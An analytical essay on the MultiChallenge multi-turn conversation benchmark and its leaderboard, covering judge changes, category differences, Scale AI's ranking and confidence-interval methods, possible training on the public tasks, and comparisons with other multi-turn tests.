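The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 42.75 with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT 6.1 Sol scored 39 points higher, but Scale AI had changed the judge and 54 of the tasks by then.

Two models in the updated ranking also have scores from April 2025 with GPT-4o as the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro has gained only 1.7 points since then, and GPT-4.1 only 1.1, from 38.3 in OpenAI's own test to 39.43. The judge, the questions and probably the answers all changed, so the gains can't be attributed to any one change. The change of judge alone might have raised the scores more. Correcting the April scores for GPT-4o's 2025 error rates gives about 57.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.3 for GPT-4.1. The new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may be fairly strict, or the two models may have done slightly worse the second time.

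The change of judge could matter more for a model as strong as GPT 6.1 Sol. If 82% of its answers really are good, it would have scored about 72% with GPT-4o as the judge, which is still 29 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The revised questions may account for a few more points. Most of the rise since January 2025 therefore comes from models giving better answers to these tasks, though that could be because they trained on them.

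### Differences between the categories

Models scored about 38.5 on average in reliable version editing, and the best reached 57.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.96 in inference memory, and several others passed 70. Gupta and Siegel conclude that models have made real gains in inference memory and instruction retention, while version editing and self-coherence remain "stubbornly difficult".

In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 37% of inference-memory tasks and 24% of version-editing tasks when people graded its answers. The best scores of March 2026 are more than twice as high in both categories, at 82% and 57.5%. The failure rate fell more in inference memory, from 63% to 18%, than in version editing, where it fell from 76% to 42.5%.

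Gupta and Siegel suggest that editing earlier versions is qualitatively harder for models than following instructions or recalling information. The scores can't show this, because a category's difficulty depends on which tasks its writers kept, and the selection rule set a minimum difficulty but no maximum. If the writers happened to set subtler traps for version editing than for the other categories, it would appear hardest whatever the models' underlying abilities.

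The version editing category is also small, with only 40 tasks. If those tasks are treated as a sample of version editing in general, a score of 57.50 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Another reason for caution is that Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, passed 36.6% of the version editing tasks in 2025, and the average for the much stronger models of 2026 is barely higher.

### Model families and open models

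Gemini models improved the most, according to Gupta and Siegel, nearly doubling their score from the earliest generation to the latest. The oldest Gemini model in the ranking, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 36.35, but it belongs to Google's smaller and cheaper Flash line. Within the Pro line, the score rose 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

Gupta and Siegel found the least improvement in Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 51.58 with thinking, the setting in which a model reasons before it answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.97. Nearly all of that gain came with Claude Opus 4, which scored 58.62. Claude also started from a higher score than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which left it less room to improve. They call Claude 3.7 Sonnet the strongest model when the test launched, but Anthropic released it a month later.

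Scale AI was wrong when it wrote in the 2026 update that open models needed to close a gap of 15 to 20 points. It named DeepSeek V3.1 (46.10), GPT-OSS 120B (45.34) and Qwen3-235B (41.22). But Scale Labs had listed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, since February with a score of 61.39, only 4.3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. An older open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had scored 55.42.

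The gap has since widened again, at least among models with known scores. GPT 6.1 Sol is 20.6 points ahead of Kimi K2.5, which is now an old model. Newer open models may have scored higher than it without reaching the top three.

### How Scale AI turns scores into ranks

Each model's score on the leaderboard has a 95% confidence interval, such as 65.67 ± 2.20 for Gemini 3 Pro. Scale AI counts one model as significantly better than another if the bottom of its interval is above the top of the other's. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better than it, so models with different scores can share a rank.

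| Model | Score | Interval | Rank in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.67 | 63.47 to 67.87 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 63.41 | 61.30 to 65.52 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 63.19 | 61.56 to 64.82 | 1 |
| o3-pro | 62.40 | 59.91 to 64.89 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.39 | 60.93 to 61.85 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.99 | 54.92 to 63.06 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 58.97 | 58.55 to 59.39 | 6 |
| o3 | 56.62 | 53.30 to 59.94 | 5 |

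By this rule, Gemini 3 Pro shared first place with three OpenAI models in February. The March post calls it the best-performing model and doesn't mention the tie.

Further down, the rule places o3 above Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, although o3's score is 2.35 points lower. This is because o3-pro counts as significantly better than Claude but not than o3. Its interval starts at 59.91, which is above the top of Claude's interval (59.39) but just below the top of o3's (59.94). GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking are only 0.02 points apart in score but four places apart in rank.

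A wide interval means that a model's score is uncertain, and under the rule, that uncertainty can improve the model's rank. The rule is reasonable for grouping models that the data can't separate, but less suitable for ranking them, because a model with erratic results can end up above one that reliably scores higher.

The rule also produces more ties than its intervals require. If two scores each have an interval of ± 2, they tie under the rule unless they differ by more than 4 points, whereas the usual test for a difference needs a gap of 2.8. In October, GPT 6.1 Sol scored 81.95 ± 4.16, Gemini 4 Argon 78.70 ± 5.30 and Muse Spark 75.52 ± 4.05. All three would share first place under the rule, although the highest and lowest scores differ by 6.4 points.

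### What the intervals measure

A different set of 273 tasks of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. If a model passes 60% of the tasks, the usual formula for the 95% margin gives:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 273) = 0.058, or 5.8 points

The category average is a little less certain, at about ± 6.2 points, because it gives extra weight to the small categories.

Scale Labs lists much narrower intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking has a margin of ± 0.42 points, only slightly more than the 0.37 points that a single task adds to the overall pass rate. The intervals also differ too much from model to model. The published margins run from 0.38 to 4.07 points, while the margin from the choice of tasks would be between 5 and 6 points for each of the 29 models in the April ranking.

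The margins must therefore measure something else, most likely how much a model's score varied when Scale AI ran the same tasks several times. The number of runs is unknown, but three per model would fit the margins well. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of spread, since the results can fall close together by luck. If every model really varied by the same amount, luck alone would give about two of the 29 models a margin below 0.5 and about four a margin above 3. The ranking has three models below 0.5 and five above 3. So o3's wide interval, which lifted it above Claude, may be largely due to luck.

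Variation between runs matters when comparing models on these particular tasks. Someone choosing a model for other conversations also needs to consider how much scores would change with different tasks. The intervals leave that out, so ± 0.42 greatly overstates how precisely the test measures conversational ability.

Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise answer than comparing their totals. Both models face the same tasks, so a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores and hardly affects the gap. The tasks that both pass or both fail drop out, and only the ones on which the models differ count:

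margin for the gap ≈ 1.96 × √(number of tasks that only one model passes) ÷ 273

Suppose that, of the 273 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro passes 28 that GPT-5.1 fails, and GPT-5.1 passes 22 that Gemini fails. Gemini then leads by 6 tasks, or 2.2 points, close to the actual gap in February. The 95% margin of error on that lead is 1.96 × √50 ÷ 273, or 5.1 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of 273 tasks, it would have been 8.0 points, and each set would have needed nearly 680 tasks to reduce it to 5.1.

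Even a margin of 5.1 points is more than twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so in this example the data would not show that Gemini 3 Pro is better at such conversations. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 6.1 Sol is 16.3 points, which is larger than even the margin of about 7 points for separate sets of tasks. Scale AI's ranking page gives only totals, so outsiders who want the more precise comparison have to run the models themselves.

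### The low score of Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.02 without thinking but 37.15 with thinking at its maximum setting, which looks like a mistake. The lower score is 14 points below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model a year older, and just above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is last. Thinking normally helps on this test. For example, GPT-5.1 scores 63.41 with thinking and 51.23 in its Instant version.

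Scale Labs already listed both scores in February and still showed them in April, without an explanation. Gupta and Siegel mention neither score, and their account of the Claude family ends with the older Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 does not seem generally weak when it thinks. With thinking on, it was in the top three of another Scale AI ranking, VisualToolBench, in March, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmarks. On MultiChallenge, it may have used up its output limit on reasoning and never got to the answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes a similar problem on a test of abstract puzzles, where o3 and o4-mini often returned nothing at high reasoning effort. ARC Prize left those runs out of its ranking.

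If MultiChallenge counts a missing answer as a failure, about a third of Claude's answers would have to be missing to lower its score from 56.02 to 37.15. The narrow interval of ± 2.16 would mean this happened about equally often in each run. Scale AI's program might instead have sent the judge the model's reasoning along with its answer. A model that considered a pecan pie and rejected it could then fail the question about nuts. Or the model might really do worse when it thinks for very long. Reading 20 of the failed answers would probably show which explanation is right.

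A smaller fault of the same kind would be hard to spot. If a model with a score of 60 lost 5% of its answers, it would drop to 57, and those 3 points are more than the gap between first and third place in February. One possible case is o4-mini, which scores 44.90 in the ranking at high reasoning effort, 12.6 points less than OpenAI reported with a different judge. For o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the difference was between 4 and 7 points. Publishing the number of missing answers next to each score would remove the doubt.

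### Training on the test

The original tasks have been public since January 2025, so any model trained since then could have learned from them, by accident or on purpose. Researchers still use the public copy. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), for instance, describes the original 273 tasks and cites the public repository as their source.

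To prevent this, Scale Labs allows a model into a ranking only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. That rule can work for secret tasks, but not for MultiChallenge. OpenAI published its own results on the test in April 2025, and Scale AI has since ranked GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT 6.1 Sol. The update also gives little protection. If Scale AI changed only the questions in the 54 revised tasks, all the conversations are the same as before, and a model could already have been trained on them.

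The scores are some evidence against wholesale memorisation. A model that had memorised good answers should do well in every category, but in March the best version-editing score was 24 points below the best inference-memory score. Such a model also should not need to think at length, yet GPT-5.1 gained 12 points from doing so. Neither argument covers the models that led in October, whose category scores are not in the overview.

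A developer can also train for the test without using its tasks, by writing similar ones. *Rufus-Air*, by Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes the results of doing this. The team trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in eight stages. One stage used 13,000 invented conversations, in which a language model played the user and tried to make other models fail. Each conversation came with questions about the final answer, such as whether it avoids shellfish because of an allergy mentioned in the first turn. Scale AI had made the MultiChallenge tasks in much the same way. The stage also used 14,000 single requests with several requirements each, such as a word limit for every paragraph.

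| Test | Before the stage | After the stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 | +24.7 |
| AdvancedIF (following instructions) | 45.5 | 62.9 | +17.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 63.8 | 77.8 | +14.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.5 | 94.5 | +4.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 67.9 | 71.1 | +3.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 87.6 | 86.4 | −1.2 |

The model improved most on MultiChallenge, but it also improved on the other instruction tests, so it had learned more than the quirks of one benchmark. IFBench is especially useful evidence because it contains kinds of requirement that IFEval, the older test, lacks. But both tests resemble the single requests more than the conversations, so they don't show how far the conversation training would carry over to a real exchange about a dinner or a workshop.

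The finished model scored 65.8. GLM-4.5-Air, the official model built on the same base, scored 36.0 when Chang and colleagues tested it the same way. The two were less than 2 points apart on GPQA. A 30-point difference on MultiChallenge can therefore come entirely from the later stages of training, with hardly any difference in scientific knowledge. When a company's score jumps, the company may have started training for this kind of task, and its models may have improved much less in other kinds of conversation.

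Chang and colleagues also searched for leaked test tasks in the nine million examples they used for the first stage, all from public collections. They took about 20 eight-word phrases from each task and removed any example that contained at least half of them. They found no matches for MultiChallenge. For mathematics they also used more sensitive methods, and confirmed 68 matches between examples and test problems, nearly all from the 2024 AIME competition. An exhaustive phrase search found 26 of these. They found the other 42 only by searching for similar meaning and checking the results by hand. They did not run that second search for MultiChallenge, so they could have missed reworded copies. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the tasks had spread widely through these public collections. The search did not cover the private data of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

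A fair check for training on MultiChallenge's public tasks needs new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. A low score on a harder test could have other causes. GPT-5.5, the best model on *Hy-MultiTurn*, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its answers, but those conversations are in Chinese and run to as many as 76 turns. Scale AI could write comparable tasks, keep them secret, and run both sets on current models and on open models from before January 2025, which can't have trained on the public tasks. If the current models' scores fell much more on the new tasks than the older models' did, training on the public tasks would be the likely reason.

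Scale AI already has some unpublished tasks, which it left out because no judge could grade them. Scale Labs still promises to release them once a model can. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be able to grade some of them. The tasks would be most useful for the check if Scale AI used them before releasing them.

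## Other tests of multi-turn conversation

Even with a perfect judge, MultiChallenge could give a high score to a model that handles real conversations badly, so it is useful to compare its results with those of tests designed differently. Those results support the finding that models struggle to revise a text without damaging it, but they conflict with MultiChallenge on how much reasoning helps.

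### One answer to someone else's conversation

The main limitation of MultiChallenge is that a model answers only once, after a history it didn't write, so its own errors never build up. In the workshop task, the model receives several finished versions of a schedule and has to pick the right one. In real use, the model would have written those versions itself. If it had dropped a session from the second version, the third would probably lack that session too, unless the user noticed. MultiChallenge can't measure how often a model makes such mistakes or whether it recovers from them. The model also can't ask a question and use the reply, which is often the best response to an unclear request.

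Gosai and colleagues, who kept fixed histories for the spoken version of the test, point out that prepared user messages may stop making sense once a model gives an unexpected answer. For example, "book the second one" only works if the second item in the model's list is the expected one. A fixed history puts every model in the same situation, so the same rubric question fits every answer.

MultiChallenge also has no single-message version of its tasks for comparison. A model that recommends a film rated 15 may have lost track of the user's rule, or it may not know the film's rating. In the second case, it would have failed even if the user had put everything in one message.

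### Requests revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same requests both in a single message and, in separate conversations, in pieces. The roughly 600 requests came from existing tests of six kinds of work, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. In these conversations, GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tested model replied to each message, and its replies stayed in the conversation.

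In an example from the first version of the paper (May 2025), Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and adds the details later. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours (60 ÷ 20). The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

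The 15 models did 39% worse on average when the request was split across several messages. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 in programming and from 93.0 to 46.0 in database queries. The models kept 95% of their original performance when the pieces were listed in one message, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The scoring favoured the multi-message version, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and only its best attempt counted.

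The models mostly became less consistent. Each model attempted every request ten times. Performance in good runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. On MultiChallenge, such swings would partly cancel out over 273 tasks, so Scale AI's narrow intervals may not reveal them.

In one variation, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating every piece in a single message. The models improved, but they still did worse than when they received only that list. Since the last message contained everything they needed, the rest of the conversation, including their own wrong answers, must have hurt their performance. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses. The model tested on MultiChallenge has made no earlier guesses to rely on.

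Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, not a measurement of real conversations. They think losses in real conversations are probably larger, because their simulated user never changes its mind or gives up. But real users might correct the model's wrong guesses, which would make the losses smaller.

### The same experiment on newer models

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% in Python programming.

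Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the simulation with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and dispute the explanation. They argue that an early guess is reasonable, because users expect a provisional answer, and that the problem arises when the user doesn't correct the guess and the model takes this as approval. They use a second model to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction for the first to answer. Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Math*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores that appear to come from this study. GPT-5.2's score in mathematics falls from 94.5 to 69.6 when the request comes in pieces, and the rewriting raises it to 80.6. This improvement fits either explanation, because the rewriting clarifies the request and also removes the first model's earlier answers from its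 input.

Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and more training can't close the gap by themselves, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. This doesn't fit the simulation, in which the user has supplied every piece of the request by the end. It also conflicts with the results of a later paper. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold off answering at first and then answer as they would have answered the complete request. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on requests given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. But the simulation never penalises waiting, and people who want a quick first answer might find such a model annoying.

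### Where reasoning helps

The table compares four OpenAI models on both tests. The first two columns of scores are averages of Laban and colleagues' results over the six kinds of work. The last column gives OpenAI's own MultiChallenge scores from 2025.

| Model | Request in one message | Request in pieces | MultiChallenge, o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.4 | 38.1 | 25.6 |
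| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 44.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 |
| o3 | 70.1 | 43.3 | 60.4 |

The first three models rank in the same order on both tests. The exception is o3, the only one that reasons before it answers. It beats GPT-4.1 by 14 points on MultiChallenge but is almost 6 points behind when requests come in pieces. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, led GPT-4.1 by 13.6 points on MultiChallenge in April 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge, but averaged 47.3 on requests in pieces, slightly less than GPT-4.1.

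The difference in design could explain this. On MultiChallenge, a model can think about the whole conversation before giving its only answer. In the simulation, it has to reply when it knows very little. Laban and colleagues found that reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had said.

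Xu and colleagues also used fixed histories for ComplexIF, and reasoning again helped a lot. Qwen3.5 27B met all the requirements in 37.6% of the tasks that a program grades with thinking switched on, up from 22.3% with it off.

### How much length matters

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues saw no trend in MultiChallenge scores as the number of turns increased, but the way they selected conversations may have hidden one. They kept only conversations that at least three of the six models failed, which would make short and long ones about equally hard even if length affects difficulty in ordinary use.

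ComplexIF offers better evidence, because Xu and colleagues set the number of turns and the number of requirements separately. The part graded by a program has 1,245 tasks, each with four to ten user messages and up to three requirements, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Models met requirements from the opening message as often as those from just before the final answer, and longer conversations made no detectable difference. Models did pass fewer tasks when there were more requirements. On average, the 14 models passed 33.4% of tasks with one requirement, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks in this part. However, Xu and colleagues discarded tasks that a strong model failed eight times in a row, which may have removed some conversations where length hurt performance.

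Laban and colleagues split 31 requests into two to eight pieces and concluded that the number of pieces matters little once there are two. Their figures are less clear-cut, because the gap between a model's good and bad runs was wider with eight messages than with two. For GPT-4o, the gap was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o mini, it was 32, 45 and 56 points.

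Length seems to matter more in speech and in very long conversations. Gosai and colleagues found that models passed 33.3% of the shorter self-coherence tasks in the spoken test but only 20.0% of those with three to five minutes of user audio. Xu and colleagues report that in *SEQUOR* (2026), a test with 50-turn conversations, accuracy falls as the conversation grows, most of all when the user keeps adding requirements. MultiChallenge stops at ten turns, so its flat trend doesn't show whether length matters in much longer conversations.

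### Revising a text

Reliable version editing was the lowest-scoring MultiChallenge category in March 2026. Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, have a related weakness. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five agents write reports on questions from experts and then revise the reports. A language model compared each draft with a list of points a good report should cover, and a simulated user asked for a missing point or a change of format.

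The agents made over 90% of the requested changes in most cases, but they damaged other parts of the report. When the user asked them to add one missing point, an average of 31% of the points already covered got worse or disappeared. For formatting changes, which should not affect the content, the figure was 21%. Some of this may be noise, because a slightly harsher verdict on an unchanged passage counts as damage. But four of the five agents also covered less overall after adding the missing point.

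Earlier corrections didn't always last either. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research agent made 90% of the requested additions in its first revision, but its fourth version contained only 66% of all the additions requested by then.

The study confirms that revision is a weakness, but it can't show that revision is harder than the other MultiChallenge categories, because it didn't test them. The agents also ran on older models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, though models of that time could evidently handle the task. When Chen and colleagues gave the revision to a small Qwen model that was good at following instructions, the damage from adding a point fell from 29.6% to 10.7% for OpenAI's agent.

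MultiChallenge may understate the problem, since a schedule that drops the lunch break still passes if the rubric question covers only the workshop's ending time.

ComplexIF has no category for returning to an earlier version, but its results suggest why models could score so low on version editing. If a model managed each of the three steps (finding the right version, copying it and applying the change) 83% of the time, independently, it would complete all three 57% of the time (0.83³). In March 2026, the best score was close to 83% in inference memory and close to 57% in version editing. Version editing may simply involve more steps, none of them harder than an inference memory task.

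### The spoken and Russian versions

Audio MultiChallenge, the spoken version, uses recordings of 47 people. It replaces version editing with voice editing, in which users correct themselves aloud, such as by changing an order from four items to six. Some inference memory tasks depend on sounds. For example, if heavy rain is audible early on and the user later asks what to wear, the model should take the rain into account. The conversation history is fixed, and the model receives the user's turns as audio and the assistant's turns as text.

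When Gosai and colleagues published the test in December 2025, models had their lowest average score on voice editing, which matches their weakness in version editing. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on self-coherence (41%) than on voice editing (50%). Inference memory was also among the hardest categories on average, although it is the category where models do best in text. Part of the reason is that some of its tasks depend on sounds, and models did much worse on these than on tasks about what the user had said.

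In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best score on the spoken test, 60.40, according to Scale Labs. Among models that answer in speech, the best score was 48.45.

Tsymboi and colleagues ran the written test in Russian and English. They warn that a Russian answer can follow a rule written for English in many valid forms, because Russian word endings change and word order is free. A good Russian answer could therefore fail a strict question about exact wording, so a lower score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model converses worse in Russian.

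Progress has been much faster on the written test than on the spoken one. Gemini 4 Argon scored 13 points more than Gemini 3 Pro in text (78.70 versus 65.67) but less than 4 points more in speech (58.41 versus 54.65), and the speech difference is within the margin of error. Speech adds difficulties, and the spoken test is graded more strictly, with several rubric questions per task instead of one. But developers may also have trained their models on written tasks like those in MultiChallenge, as Amazon's team did, and such training may help less when the user speaks.
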